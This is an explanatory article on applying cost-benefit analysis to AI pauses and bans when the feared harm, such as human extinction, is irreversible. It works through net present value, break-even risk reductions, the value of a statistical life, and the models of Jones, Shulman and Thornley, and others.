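# Cost-benefit tests for restricting AI when the feared harm is irreversible

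## What a cost-benefit test of an AI restriction compares

Cost-benefit analysis judges a policy by adding up its good and bad effects on the people it affects, usually in money, and comparing the totals. Governments use it mostly for pollution limits, safety standards and similar rules. In the United States, executive orders have required some version of it for significant federal regulations since 1981. More recently, economists have begun to apply the same reasoning to artificial intelligence. A restriction here means any rule that delays, limits or forbids building or using an AI system. The case for one often rests on a harm that nobody could repair, with human extinction as the extreme example. The question is whether the ordinary tools of policy appraisal can justify a restriction on the grounds that the feared harm is permanent.

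### From a six-month pause to a permanent ban

Proposed restrictions vary widely in length. In March 2023, more than 1,000 researchers and executives called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for at least six months. A year later, *The right way to regulate AI* (2024), a commentary in the Oman Observer, noted that no discernible pause had followed. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models two rival countries, uses a 36-month pause. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a longer one. It says that five years might cut the risk substantially compared with the current race, but might not be enough.

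Other schemes release the technology in stages. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy that can switch from an old technology to a risky new one sector by sector. In their model, gradual adoption is best, and a regulator who cannot set a separate tax for each sector can still do some good by keeping the new technology out of the most dangerous sectors until a disaster looks unlikely. The strictest option is a permanent ban. In Chen's (2026) *Hedging the Singularity*, a household can permanently veto AI development by giving up a fixed fraction of its consumption forever.

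### The world without the restriction

To judge an AI restriction, an analyst projects two futures, one with the rule and one without, and counts only the differences between them, rather than comparing the world after the rule with the world today. The future without the rule is the baseline. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2024) defines the baseline in its *Guidelines for Preparing Economic Analyses* as the best assessment of how the world would evolve without the rule.

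AI could cause a catastrophe with or without a restriction. *Agreements Have a Clock* uses illustrative probabilities of 10% if neither country races ahead, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. With these figures, a country that stops racing lowers the risk by 20 percentage points if its rival is still racing, but by only 10 if its rival has already stopped. The benefit of the same rule therefore depends on the baseline.

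The rule can also create new dangers. *Regulatory Impact Analysis*, a primer for federal agencies from the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, calls these countervailing risks and gives the example of fuel-economy standards that make light trucks less safe. A restriction on AI might let a less careful developer take the lead, or keep a useful medical tool from patients. The primer also advises agencies to compare their preferred option with a stricter one and a milder one. This is useful for AI restrictions because a three-year pause may look much better than no pause but worse than a one-year pause.

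### Net present value

Most effects of an AI restriction are uncertain, and many lie far in the future. To account for uncertainty, economists calculate an expected value by multiplying each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. A 1% chance of losing 1,000 therefore counts as a loss of 10. To account for time, they apply a discount rate, which reduces the weight of a benefit or loss for each year it is delayed. At 3% a year, a benefit of 100 that arrives in 50 years is worth about 23 today. Analysts adjust for inflation separately.

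Together these give the net present value, or NPV, of a policy:

$$\text{NPV} = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \frac{E[B_t - C_t]}{(1+r)^t}$$

Here $B_t$ and $C_t$ are the benefits and costs in year $t$, both measured as differences from the baseline. The symbol $E$ denotes the expected value, $r$ is the discount rate and $T$ is the last year the analyst considers. A policy passes if its NPV is above zero, and among several policies the one with the highest NPV ranks first. *Circular No. A-94 Revised*, from the White House Office of Management and Budget, makes this the standard criterion for government programmes.

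Acemoglu and Lensman use a continuous version of the same sum as the objective of their imagined planner:

$$V(0) = E\left[\int_0^{\infty} e^{-\rho t}\,[Y(t) - D(t)]\,dt\right]$$

$Y$ is output, $D$ is the damage that the new technology does and $\rho$ is the discount rate. They assume that the discount rate exceeds the new technology's growth rate, because otherwise the total would be infinite and could not be used to rank policies. They also assume that one unit of damage cancels exactly one unit of output. That is reasonable for cyberattacks or lost jobs, but they acknowledge in a footnote that it may not hold for existential risk, the risk of extinction or an equally permanent destruction of humanity's prospects.

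### Compensation, and who is left to receive it

A policy with a positive NPV can still cause a great deal of misery, because the people who gain from it are often not the people who lose. Under the economist Vilfredo Pareto's stricter standard, a change is acceptable only if it makes someone better off and nobody worse off, and hardly any large policy would pass. In 1939 Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a weaker standard, on which cost-benefit analysis still rests. As the EPA describes it, a policy passes if those who gain could fully compensate those who lose and still be better off, even if they never pay that compensation. Analysts measure each person's gain or loss by the amount that person would pay for the change or accept to put up with it.

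Chen illustrates this for AI with a household that starts with 70% of all consumption and owners of private AI capital who start with 30%. A "singularity", a sudden leap in AI productivity, then raises total consumption by half but halves the household's share. If total consumption was originally 100, the household's consumption falls from 70 to 52.5 while the owners' rises from 30 to 97.5. The owners could make up the household's loss of 17.5 and still be 50 better off than before, so AI development passes the Kaldor-Hicks test even if they never compensate the household.

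The same example contains a 5% chance that a singularity kills everyone, but this has no effect on the verdict because Chen counts only the surplus from outcomes in which people survive. Development would also pass the test if the chance were 50% or 99%. AI agents wrote nearly all of the paper to Chen's specification, and Chen warns in a preface that one of its propositions is wrong unless extinction risk is left out. Still, the omission points to a real difficulty, because after extinction nobody is left to pay or receive compensation. Chen says in the preface that consumption after extinction is better treated as undefined than as zero.

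Economists can partly get around this by asking how much compensation living people would accept in advance for a slightly higher chance of dying. Regulators already do something similar when they use the value of a statistical life. The method works well for small risks but much less well for large ones, because money is of little use to someone who will almost certainly die before spending it, and people who would never be born cannot say what they would accept.

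It is also not settled whose losses should count. On the most inclusive view the EPA describes, everyone the policy may affect has standing, wherever and whenever they live. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs tells agencies to focus on citizens and residents of the United States and to report effects abroad separately. The choice hardly matters for a rule on paint fumes, but for extinction, including everyone alive instead of only Americans multiplies the number of deaths counted by more than twenty.

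### The break-even risk reduction

Suppose that an analyst has nevertheless put a figure on the catastrophe. Call that loss $L$, call the cost of the restriction $C$, both in present value, and let $\Delta p$ be the amount by which the restriction lowers the probability of catastrophe. The expected benefit is $\Delta p \times L$. The restriction pays for itself when this exceeds $C$, so the break-even risk reduction is

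$$\Delta p^{*} = \frac{C}{L}$$

With a cost of 2 and a loss of 1,000, a restriction must lower the probability of the loss by at least 0.002, or 0.2 percentage points. A fall from 10% to 9.8% is enough, and so is a fall from 1% to 0.8%. But if the baseline probability is only 0.1%, no restriction with that cost can pass the test, even one that removes the danger completely.

The test depends on how much a restriction reduces the probability that AI destroys humanity. Arguments about AI risk usually focus on that probability itself, which technologists call "p(doom)", but it only sets a ceiling on what a restriction could achieve. Someone who puts doom at 50% and thinks it unavoidable has no more reason to support a pause than someone who puts it at zero. The reduction also has to be net of any risks the restriction adds. A rule that removes 0.5 percentage points of risk at home and adds 0.4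 elsewhere achieves a net reduction of 0.1 points, which is too little in the example above.

The cost side depends heavily on how long the rule lasts, because a pause postpones the benefits of AI while a permanent ban forfeits them. Imagine that AI would bring a constant yearly benefit for ever, with a present value of 100 at a discount rate of 3%. Six months' delay then costs about 1.5, three years' delay about 8.5, and a permanent ban the whole 100. Against a loss of 1,000, the break-even risk reductions are roughly 0.15, 0.85 and 10 percentage points. (A growing stream of benefits would change these figures, and so would a pause that let some uses continue.)

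A pause lastingly reduces the probability of catastrophe only if somebody uses the time to make the technology safer. If developers resume after three years exactly as they would have done before, the catastrophe may come three years later. The benefit of the pause is then three more years of life for everyone.

The cost of a restriction can be negative. In the baseline example of *Agreements Have a Clock*, each country gains 1.5 units when both stop racing: 0.9 from lower risk and 0.6 from saved development costs. Both would therefore gain from stopping even if risk did not fall. The paper says that no evidence guides the values it gives to AI's benefits, so the example shows how the accounting works but not how large the real gain would be.

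### Three senses of "irreversible"

So far, the permanence of a harm has affected the calculation only by making $L$ large. Whether it should play any further role depends on what "irreversible" means. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, points out that in one sense every event is irreversible because time runs in one direction, so an afternoon of tennis is as irreversible as a war. A cost-benefit test needs a narrower definition.

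In its plainest use, a harm is irreversible if undoing it is physically impossible. Extinction qualifies. A disaster that kills a great many people may not qualify as a loss for humanity as a whole, however terrible it is, since the survivors might rebuild. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) draws the line by asking whether human existence, sufficient civilisational capacity and meaningful agency can still be preserved or recovered, and puts the burden on whoever claims a permanent loss to explain why every realistic route back would be closed. The paper also splits the risk that runs through a catastrophe into two factors:

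$$p_{\text{existential,cat}} = p_{\text{cat}} \times I_{\text{cat}}$$

Existential risk is the probability of a catastrophe multiplied by the probability that a catastrophe, if it happens, is permanent. Only this product belongs in a cost-benefit test. If a restriction cuts the probability of a catastrophe from 10% to 4%, mostly by preventing disasters from which people would have recovered, the probability that a catastrophe is permanent might rise from 20% to 40%. Existential risk would still fall from 2% to 1.6%.

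A harm can also be irreversible because undoing it would cost too much. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that once schools have built their teaching around language models, it may be impossible to withdraw them, even after it becomes clear that pupils learn less. "Impossible" is probably too strong, since schools could go back to paper and a power grid could go back to human operators, though nobody may want to pay for it. Unlike extinction, this kind of irreversible harm has a limit, because people who decline to pay for removal presumably judge the continuing harm to be smaller than the cost of removal. This irreversibility is also a matter of degree, and Acemoglu and Lensman model it as a probability that a given sector will be unable to switch back.

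Finally, people call a loss irreversible when the thing lost was unique. Sunstein has species and wild rivers in mind, but the permanent loss of political freedom is a fair AI example. A government that used AI surveillance to make itself irremovable might leave its subjects alive and even rich, but money could not buy a substitute for the freedom they had lost. Sunstein adds that a unique thing need not be infinitely valuable, since people often trade off friendships and beaches against other things, so a cost-benefit test can still count the loss. But the Kaldor-Hicks standard is harder to apply to such a loss, because it assumes that some payment would fully compensate the losers.

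A harm can be irreversible in any of these senses and still not justify restriction. Losing a wisdom tooth is irreversible, as Sunstein says, but it doesn't call for a policy, because the harm has to be large as well as lasting. Restriction can also cause permanent losses, such as the death of a patient during a pause from a cancer that a delayed AI system would have caught.

### What the formula leaves open

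An analyst computing the NPV of a real AI restriction lacks some of the necessary inputs. Extinction has no market price to use for $L$, and the present value of a distant loss can be almost nothing or enormous depending on the discount rate. The probabilities needed to calculate $E[B_t - C_t]$ are even harder to obtain, because there is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to estimate their frequency. If the worst outcomes are bad enough, the expected value may depend almost entirely on guesses about the least likely cases, which makes it doubtful whether decisions should be based on it.

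The formula as written also assumes that a government decides only once. A government could restrict now and relax later, or allow a little and watch what happens. The chance to decide again with better information has an option value, which a single comparison of "restrict" with "do not restrict" leaves out. This value depends on how fast anyone learns and on whether rival companies and states advance in the meantime.

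## Putting a money value on the risk of extinction

The loss $L$ in the break-even formula has no market price, but people trade money against their own risk of dying when they take a dangerous job or buy a safer car. Economists use these trades to calculate the value of a statistical life (VSL), which is the amount people pay for small cuts in their risk of death, scaled up to one death avoided. Multiplying the VSL by the number of people alive gives a price for extinction, or at least for the deaths of those people.

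### What people pay for a little more safety

The EPA's page *Mortality Risk Valuation* gives the example of 100,000 people who would each pay $100 to lower their chance of dying next year by 1 in 100,000. On average, one fewer of them would die, and together they would pay $10 million, so the value of a statistical life (VSL) is $10 million. This figure is not the price of any particular person's life or the amount anyone would pay to escape certain death. The EPA thought the term misleading enough to propose "value of mortality risk reduction" instead.

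Most US estimates of the value of a statistical life (VSL) come from wages. If workers in a job with an extra 1-in-10,000 chance of death each year earn $1,000 a year more than similar workers elsewhere, the implied VSL is $10 million. Other economists look at what people spend on bike helmets and smoke alarms, or ask them in surveys what they would pay to lower their risk of death. Shulman and Thornley note in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that European agencies tend to prefer surveys. The EPA's long-standing figure rests on 26 studies, 21 of them about wages.

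Economists studying AI usually value a statistical life at $10 million, a round number that is now low. The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives $14.2 million for 2025, after the department's updates for prices and incomes. *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley 2026), for the Department of Health and Human Services, gives a central value of $14.1 million and a range from $6.6 million to $21.5 million. Both departments raise their figures as incomes grow, because richer people pay more for safety.

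Many safety rules cost far less than this per life. The newsletter Platypus Economics gives the example of airbags, which cost Americans about $6 billion a year and save about 5,000 lives, or $1.2 million per life.

US agencies have used the value of a statistical life (VSL) for decades under both parties, though The Regulatory Review's *Benefit-Cost Analysis Under Threat* (2026) describes that consensus as under strain. In a January 2026 rule on gas turbines, the EPA said it would stop putting money values on the health benefits of cleaner air while it looked for better techniques. It argued that the old figures conveyed too much certainty, according to Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026). In February 2026, by contrast, the Consumer Product Safety Commission (2026) dropped its own VSL guidance and returned to the method other agencies use.

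### Jones's model of spending on AI safety

Charles Jones, a growth economist at Stanford, applied the VSL to AI in March 2025. His question is the title of his paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). (In mid-2026, more than a year after writing it, Jones went on leave to join the Anthropic Institute, the research arm of the AI company Anthropic, as SIEPR's *Stanford economist Charles Jones named to Federal Reserve task force* records.)

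His first calculation values a life at $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. That is more than annual US GDP per person, which is about $85,000, but it is a single sum covering all of a person's remaining years. If the danger falls within the next two decades, the sum comes to roughly 5% of income a year.

This is what people would pay to remove the whole risk, and money may remove only some of it. Jones therefore builds a model with one representative person and one choice. The person has an income $y$ for a period of several years and divides it between consumption $c$ and spending $x$ on making AI safer. At the end of the period AI kills everyone with probability $\delta(x)$, which falls as spending rises. If it does not, that danger is over for good. The person chooses $x$ to maximise

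$$u(c) + (1-\delta(x))\,\beta V \qquad \text{with } c + x = y$$

Here $u(c)$ is the satisfaction from consuming now, $V$ is the value of the life still to come, and $\beta$ discounts $V$ to the present.

At the best level of spending, a dollar does equally well in either use. Economists call this the first-order condition:

$$u'(c) = -\delta'(x)\,\beta V$$

On the left is the satisfaction lost by consuming one dollar less. On the right is the cut in extinction risk which that dollar buys, multiplied by the value of the future life. Jones rearranges the condition to find $s$, the share of income that should go to safety:

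$$\frac{s}{1-s} = \eta \times \delta(x) \times \frac{\beta V}{u'(c)\,c}$$

The effectiveness of spending, $\eta$, is the percentage by which risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones multiplies it by the risk and by the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. If that value is $10 million, it equals about 180 years of average US consumption. With an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1%, the product is 0.018, so Jones concludes that spending at least 1.8% of GDP could be justified.

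To go further he has to specify how risk responds to money, and he uses

$$\delta(x) = (1-\varphi)\,\delta_0 + \varphi\,\delta_0\,e^{-\alpha x}$$

The initial risk $\delta_0$ is 1%, and $\varphi$ is the share of it that spending could ever remove, which Jones sets at half. The coefficient $\alpha$ sets how fast spending removes that share. According to his August 2025 slides, spending a full year's GDP would cut the risk from 1% to 0.75% in the baseline. With the danger ten years away, optimal spending in the model is 15.8% of GDP a year, which leaves a risk of 0.67%. The optimum falls to 5.9% if spending could remove only a fifth of the risk, or to 8.3% if a life is valued at $5 million instead of $10 million.

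Nobody knows the right inputs, so Jones also solved the model 10 million times with values drawn at random. The initial risk ranged from 0 to 2%, the share of it that could be removed from 0 to 100%, the VSL from $5 million to $15 million, and the time until the danger from 5 to 20 years. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. Optimal spending was at least 1% of GDP in 65.1% of the runs and zero in 33.1%.

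Those zeros arise when even the first dollar buys too little safety. Jones gives an approximate condition for spending nothing:

$$\xi\,T \times \text{WTP} < 1$$

Here $\xi$ is the share of the removable risk that one year's GDP would eliminate, $T$ is the number of years until the danger, and WTP is the willingness to pay to eliminate all the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. In the baseline, $\xi$ is 0.5, $T$ is 10 and WTP is 0.6, so their product is 3 and some spending is worthwhile. If spending were a fifth as effective, the product would be 0.6 and the best amount to spend would be zero. The best amount would also be zero if the initial risk were 0.1% instead of 1%.

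### A problem with the yearly figures

The March 2025 paper appears to contain an error of units. Jones's 15.8% is the share of GDP that people pay each year for ten years, which totals 1.58 years of GDP, or about $134,000 per person. But by his opening calculation, removing the entire 1% risk is worth only $100,000 per person. The spending removes a third of that risk, so its benefit is worth about $33,000 per person, a quarter of what it costs.

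The problem seems to be the $T$. Ten years of spending buy ten times as much safety work as one year but also cost ten times as much, and the condition includes only the extra work. With the cost included, $T$ cancels and the test becomes $\xi \times \text{WTP} < 1$. The baseline value is then 0.3 instead of 3, and the best amount to spend is zero. For the same reason, the rough 1.8% makes more sense as a single payment than as a yearly one. The average of 8.1% comes from the same equation, so it must be too high as well.

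Correcting the equation does not defeat the argument, but it makes the answer depend much more on the size of the risk. With Jones's other baseline values unchanged, spending becomes worthwhile at an initial risk of about 2.4%. At 5%, the lower of the median answers he cites from a survey of AI researchers, optimal spending is again about 8% of GDP a year. How far to trust such answers is a separate question. Jones himself draws a looser conclusion. He told Gilson (2026), who wrote about the work for Stanford's business school, "I can't tell you exactly what the right number is," but said it was far above current spending.

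### The Covid-19 comparison

Jones also draws a comparison with the pandemic. The United States lost about 4% of GDP as people cut back their economic activity in response to a disease with a mortality rate of around 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large, so a similar sacrifice might be worthwhile.

The pandemic is weak evidence about the right amount to spend. Jones grants that it was short and that there is little reason to think the 4% of GDP the country gave up was optimal. An earlier model he built with Robert Hall and Peter Klenow implied a willingness to pay 28% of GDP, seven times as much, to avoid a mortality rate of 0.44%. The pandemic does show that a rich society will accept a large economic loss to avoid a fairly small chance of death, at least once people are already dying.

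The economist Danial Lashkari, of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, raised another difficulty in his discussion of Jones's paper. Covid-19 plainly killed people and the cost of the response was well defined, but both the threat from AI and the remedy are harder to define. Lashkari suggests climate change as another comparison, because its trends are more predictable and its catastrophes more concrete. He puts US spending on climate mitigation and prevention at 0.6% to 1.2%, presumably of GDP.

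### A one-year delay in dollars

The break-even test doesn't require any of Jones's assumptions about effectiveness. If a life is valued at $10 million, each reduction of 0.01 percentage points in extinction risk is worth $1,000 per person, or $340 billion for 340 million Americans.

Suppose that a restriction delays advanced AI by one year and that the delay costs 2% of a $30 trillion economy, or $600 billion. The lives of 340 million people at $10 million each come to $3,400 trillion. The break-even risk reduction is therefore

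$$\Delta p^{*} = \frac{\$0.6\text{ trillion}}{\$3{,}400\text{ trillion}} \approx 0.00018$$

or about 0.018 percentage points, roughly 1 chance in 5,700. If the delay cost 10% of GDP instead, it would have to cut the risk by about 0.09 points. The 2% is only an illustration, and the sum ignores both the lives of people outside the United States and the patients whom a delayed medical AI might have saved.

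It also assumes that the cut in risk is permanent, but postponing the risk has value as well. Kearsley's central value for a year of life is $611,000 at a 3% discount rate. Postponing a 1% risk by a year would then be worth about $6,100 per person, against a cost of about $1,800. On these figures, even a delay in which nobody made AI safer could pass a cost-benefit test, provided the risk was above roughly 0.3%.

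### Safety spending and restriction are different purchases

Jones assumes that AI will be developed and asks how much to spend on making it safer. (His earlier paper considered whether to develop it at all.) The model fixes income in advance, so each dollar spent on safety reduces consumption by a dollar and does not slow AI down. A restriction would instead delay the growth and medical advances that AI would bring. Jones's estimates support a restriction only if it reduces the risk by enough that people would accept that delay.

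He leaves this possibility open. His August slides list slowing down and investing in safety research among the strategies that might work, with a question mark. Lashkari doubts that the two kinds of cost can be separated, since most proposals for reducing catastrophic AI risk also affect how AI develops. If Lashkari is right, the full cost of many safety measures includes some lost growth, which the model omits.

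A restriction also has to be better than other uses of the same money. Suppose a one-year delay costs $600 billion and lowers the risk by 0.05 points, well above break-even, but spending $600 billion on safety research would lower it by 0.2 points. The delay passes the cost-benefit test but is still the wrong choice, unless the country can afford both and the delay would still lower the risk enough to justify its cost once the research is under way.

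No one knows how much either would achieve. Jones assumed that $\xi$ was 0.5 in the baseline and between 0 and 0.99 in the simulations, because there is no comparable past research or regulation to estimate it from. His 10 million simulations show how much the answer depends on $\xi$, but they provide no evidence about its value.

### Leaving distant generations out

Shulman and Thornley reach a conclusion close to Jones's with simpler arithmetic. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies most of what longtermists want, even if future generations count for nothing. Longtermists are especially concerned with humanity's distant future, and they often say that extinction would be terrible because it would prevent an enormous number of future lives. Shulman and Thornley object that this argument is a poor guide for a democracy. If the loss of future generations outweighs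 everything else, a government should impose extreme costs on living people for minuscule cuts in the risk, and voters would not accept that.

Their example is a package of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters, which they expect to cost the United States less than $400 billion over a decade. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and suppose that the package reduces the chance of one by 0.1 percentage points. With fewer than 9 billion people in the world, each American's risk of death then falls by at least 0.055 percentage points, which saves 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after ten years of discounting at 7%. About 80% of this benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive, so the package passes the cost-benefit test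 even when only they are counted.

These inputs are deliberately pessimistic. With the 0.5-point reduction that Shulman and Thornley think more likely, a VSL of $11.8 million and a discount rate of 3%, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost. But the size of the reduction is a judgement, as it is for Jones. Shulman and Thornley defend the 0.1 points by imagining a vast number of worlds like ours and claiming that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them.

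For AI, the package contains safety research and governance work costing up to $10 billion, but no pause or ban. Shulman and Thornley count paying researchers to abandon dangerous technologies among the extreme costs of a longtermist policy, and they warn that very cautious regulation would deprive people of cures and consumer goods. On their pessimistic inputs, $10 billion of AI work must lower the risk of catastrophe by about 0.0015 percentage points to break even. The $600 billion delay would need to lower it by about 0.09 points, sixty times as much. Advocates of restriction can therefore make their case without appealing to distant generations, but they must justify a far higher cost than advocates of research.

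### Tiny risks and large ones

All these calculations apply a price for small risks to a very large loss. The EPA says its rules typically lower a person's risk of death by no more than 1 in 1,000 a year. Jones's 1% risk over a decade is at the edge of that range. A 10% risk of immediate extinction is far outside it, and multiplying the price by that risk implies that each person would pay $1 million, more than most people have.

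The error could go in either direction. Hammitt (2020), in *Valuing mortality risk in the time of COVID-19*, points out that the VSL is a rate for small changes in risk and that the standard model implies a lower rate for larger ones, though the decline is modest at first. *Averting Catastrophes that Kill*, an early version of a paper by the economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck, gives the opposite warning, that people would pay much more than the VSL to avoid a high probability of death. Both effects are plausible, because people in great danger have little reason to keep their money but cannot pay more than they have.

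Asking what share of their consumption people would give up avoids valuations larger than they could pay. In *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck (2019) used the value of a statistical life in this way and found that avoiding major pandemics is worth 10% or more of consumption each year. For AI, Growiec and Prettner's *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) values avoiding a 10% chance of immediate extinction at 87.5% of all consumption every year. That result holds only if extra consumption loses value fairly quickly as people get richer. A country could pay that much, but it is hard to imagine one voting to do so.

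The objection has less force for the one-year delay, because an analyst only needs to value a risk reduction of about 1 in 5,700, and agencies routinely put a money value on reductions of that size. Those values are still an imperfect fit if the starting risk is 10% or 20%, because the people paying for the small reduction would already be in great danger.

Very small risks are hard to value. In many surveys, people offer nearly the same amount for a large cut in risk as for a small one, and Herrera-Araujo, Rheinberger and Hammitt (2022) suggest in *Valuing non-marginal changes in mortality and morbidity risk* that the cuts may be too small to mean anything to respondents. The value also depends on the kind of death. The EPA says analysts should ideally use a value of a statistical life (VSL) drawn from the affected population and the particular risk, but the agency rarely has the time or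 money to obtain one. It does find that people pay extra to avoid cancer, and Shulman and Thornley think death by nuclear winter or an engineered plague deserves a similar premium. There are no wage data on death by AI. Still, across Kearsley's whole range of VSLs, from $6.6 million to $21.5 million, the reduction in risk at which the delay breaks even only moves between about 0.027 and 0.008 percentage points.

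### Finite budgets

The $3,400 trillion in the delay example is more than 100 times US GDP, so nobody could pay it. The figure makes sense only when multiplied by a small probability. Even then, a country could run out of income if it separately paid its full willingness to pay to reduce the risks from AI, pandemics, nuclear war and asteroids, so it should start with whatever saves the most lives per dollar.

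Health economists often use lower values. American analysts frequently cite a limit of $50,000 per quality-adjusted life-year (a year of life weighted by the person's health). Shulman and Thornley consider that figure out of date, with some reason, since it has not risen with prices or incomes since the 1990s. At $100,000, their package is worth $412 billion, barely more than its cost. At $50,000, it would fail the cost-benefit test unless it lowered the risk by more than 0.1 percentage points.

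The $600 billion delay is easier to justify at such prices, at least if it really costs that little. The life-year rows use Shulman and Thornley's estimate that preventing a catastrophe that would kill all Americans would save about 14.6 billion undiscounted life-years.

| Price of the loss | Break-even risk reduction for a $600 billion delay |
|---|---|
| $14.1 million a life (Kearsley's central value) | 0.013 points |
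| $10 million a life | 0.018 points |
| $100,000 a life-year | 0.041 points |
| $50,000 a life-year | 0.082 points |
| $1.2 million a life (the cost of saving one with airbags) | 0.15 points |

The airbag row sets the strictest test for a delay. It depends on the government finding another 500,000 lives to save at $1.2 million each, which is doubtful. Even then, someone who puts the risk of extinction at 5% would need to believe only that a year's delay removes about 3% of that risk.

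Most of the cost of restricting AI is output that companies and households lose, whereas the government pays for a vaccine programme from its budget. That loss is a real cost, but the government could not have spent all of it on hospitals instead.

### Is extinction worse than everyone dying?

Adding up VSLs treats extinction as 340 million separate deaths. Lashkari asks whether the two are equivalent, and there is good reason to think they are not. A driver who pays for an airbag expects her children, her friends and her country to carry on if she dies. The price reflects what her own survival is worth to her, but not what she would pay to ensure that they survive too.

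Many people seem to find extinction uniquely bad once they think about the future that would be lost. Shulman and Thornley cite a survey by Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber that asked whether extinction is uniquely bad compared with a disaster that kills almost everyone. Only 23% said so without prompting. The figure rose to 50% when the researchers asked people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when they asked them to suppose that future life would be much better than today's.

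A cost-benefit test can count the loss of humanity's future without giving it unlimited weight. Jones adds a single future generation, as large as the present one, and values each of its lives at twice the remaining life of an average American. That triples the value at stake. In his uncorrected model, it raises optimal spending from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP, and in the delay example it lowers the break-even reduction from 0.018 to 0.006 points. Shulman and Thornley would instead count what living people would pay for humanity's future. If each American would pay $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on measures such as refuges where survivors could rebuild.

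Either way, a larger $L$ makes every measure that reduces the risk of extinction easier to justify. This applies to safety research as much as to a restriction, so the choice between them still depends on how much risk each removes for its cost.

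## How much extinction risk growth and longer lives could justify

A permanent ban on advanced AI would remove the risk that such AI causes extinction, but would also give up any growth and medical progress that the AI would have brought. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; published in a journal in 2024 as *The AI Dilemma*), Jones calculated the highest extinction risk a society should accept in exchange for those gains. If the true risk is above that cutoff, a ban passes the cost-benefit test. The cutoffs range from under 1% to over 90%, depending mostly on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer and whether AI also makes people live longer.

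### When to stop using a dangerous AI

In Jones's simple model, a society chooses how many years $T$ to use a powerful AI. Each year of use raises everyone's consumption at a rate $g$ and carries a probability $\delta$ of killing everyone. After $T$ years, consumption per person has grown from $c_0$ to $c_0e^{gT}$, and the chance that humanity is still alive is $e^{-\delta T}$. Survivors then keep their new level of consumption for ever. (Jones lets all the growth and all the danger arrive at once, so the "years" really measure how intensively the society uses the AI.) The society chooses $T$ to maximise its expected utility:

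$$EU = e^{-\delta T}\cdot\frac{N}{\rho}\,u(c_0e^{gT})$$

Here $N$ is the number of people, $\rho$ is the discount rate, and $u(c)$ is the satisfaction a person gets from a year of consuming $c$, on a scale where being dead counts as zero.

One more year of AI costs each person a probability $\delta$ of losing $u(c)$. In return, consumption rises by $gc$, and each extra unit adds $u'(c)$ of satisfaction. The society should stop when the cost has caught up with the benefit:

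$$\delta\,u(c) = g\,c\,u'(c)$$

The population and the discount rate have dropped out because they multiply both sides equally. Rearranging gives Jones's rule:

$$v(c) \equiv \frac{u(c)}{u'(c)\,c} = \frac{g}{\delta}$$

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones spreads a $10 million value of a statistical life over 40 remaining years, which gives $250,000 a year. The average American consumes about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption. This ratio rises as people get richer, and the society should use the AI until it reaches $g/\delta$.

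Suppose AI brings 10% growth, five times the long-run American rate, with a 1% yearly risk of extinction. Then $g/\delta$ is 10, and the society should keep using AI until the value of a year of life has risen from 6 to 10. If the yearly risk is 2%, $g/\delta$ is 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so the society should stop using AI at once. The dividing line is a yearly risk of about 1.7%, a sixth of the growth rate. Jones says the 1% and 2% are made up, and any real estimate would be far too rough to tell them apart.

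### Utility curvature

How long the society should continue at a 1% risk depends on utility curvature, written as $\gamma$. Jones uses a standard formula:

$$u(c) = \bar{u} + \frac{c^{1-\gamma}}{1-\gamma} \quad (\gamma \neq 1), \qquad u(c) = \bar{u} + \log c \quad (\gamma = 1)$$

Average American consumption today is set to 1. When $\gamma$ is 1, known as log utility, every doubling of consumption adds about 0.69 to satisfaction. When $\gamma$ is 2, the first doubling from today's level adds 0.5, the second 0.25, and the third 0.125, and the total gain never exceeds 1, however many doublings follow.

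Utility is then bounded, so no amount of consumption can lift it above a ceiling. Jones sets the constant $\bar{u}$ so that a year of life is worth six years of consumption today. This puts the average American's utility at 6 already, while the ceiling is 7 with $\gamma$ at 2 and only 6.5 with $\gamma$ at 3.

At 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk, the best choices are:

| $\gamma$ | Years of AI use | Consumption multiplied by | Total chance of extinction |
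|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

With log utility, the value of a year of life rises with the logarithm of consumption, so consumption must grow 55-fold to raise that value from 6 to 10. With $\gamma$ at 2, the value rises linearly with consumption, and a 57% increase in consumption is enough.

The society gains surprisingly little by accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. Its expected utility rises from 6 to about 6.7, which a safe doubling of consumption would also achieve. With $\gamma$ at 2, the gamble is worth no more than a safe 9% rise in consumption. In either case, a safe way to raise consumption by that much would make the AI unnecessary.

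### The cutoff for a one-time risk

Jones's richer model replaces the yearly risk with a single gamble. If the society adopts AI, everyone dies immediately with probability $\delta$. If they survive, consumption grows at 10% a year for ever instead of 2%. Adoption is worthwhile as long as $\delta$ is below

$$\delta^{*} = 1 - \frac{U_{0}}{U_{\text{AI}}}$$

where $U_0$ is total discounted utility without AI and $U_{\text{AI}}$ is the same total if AI arrives and nobody dies of it.

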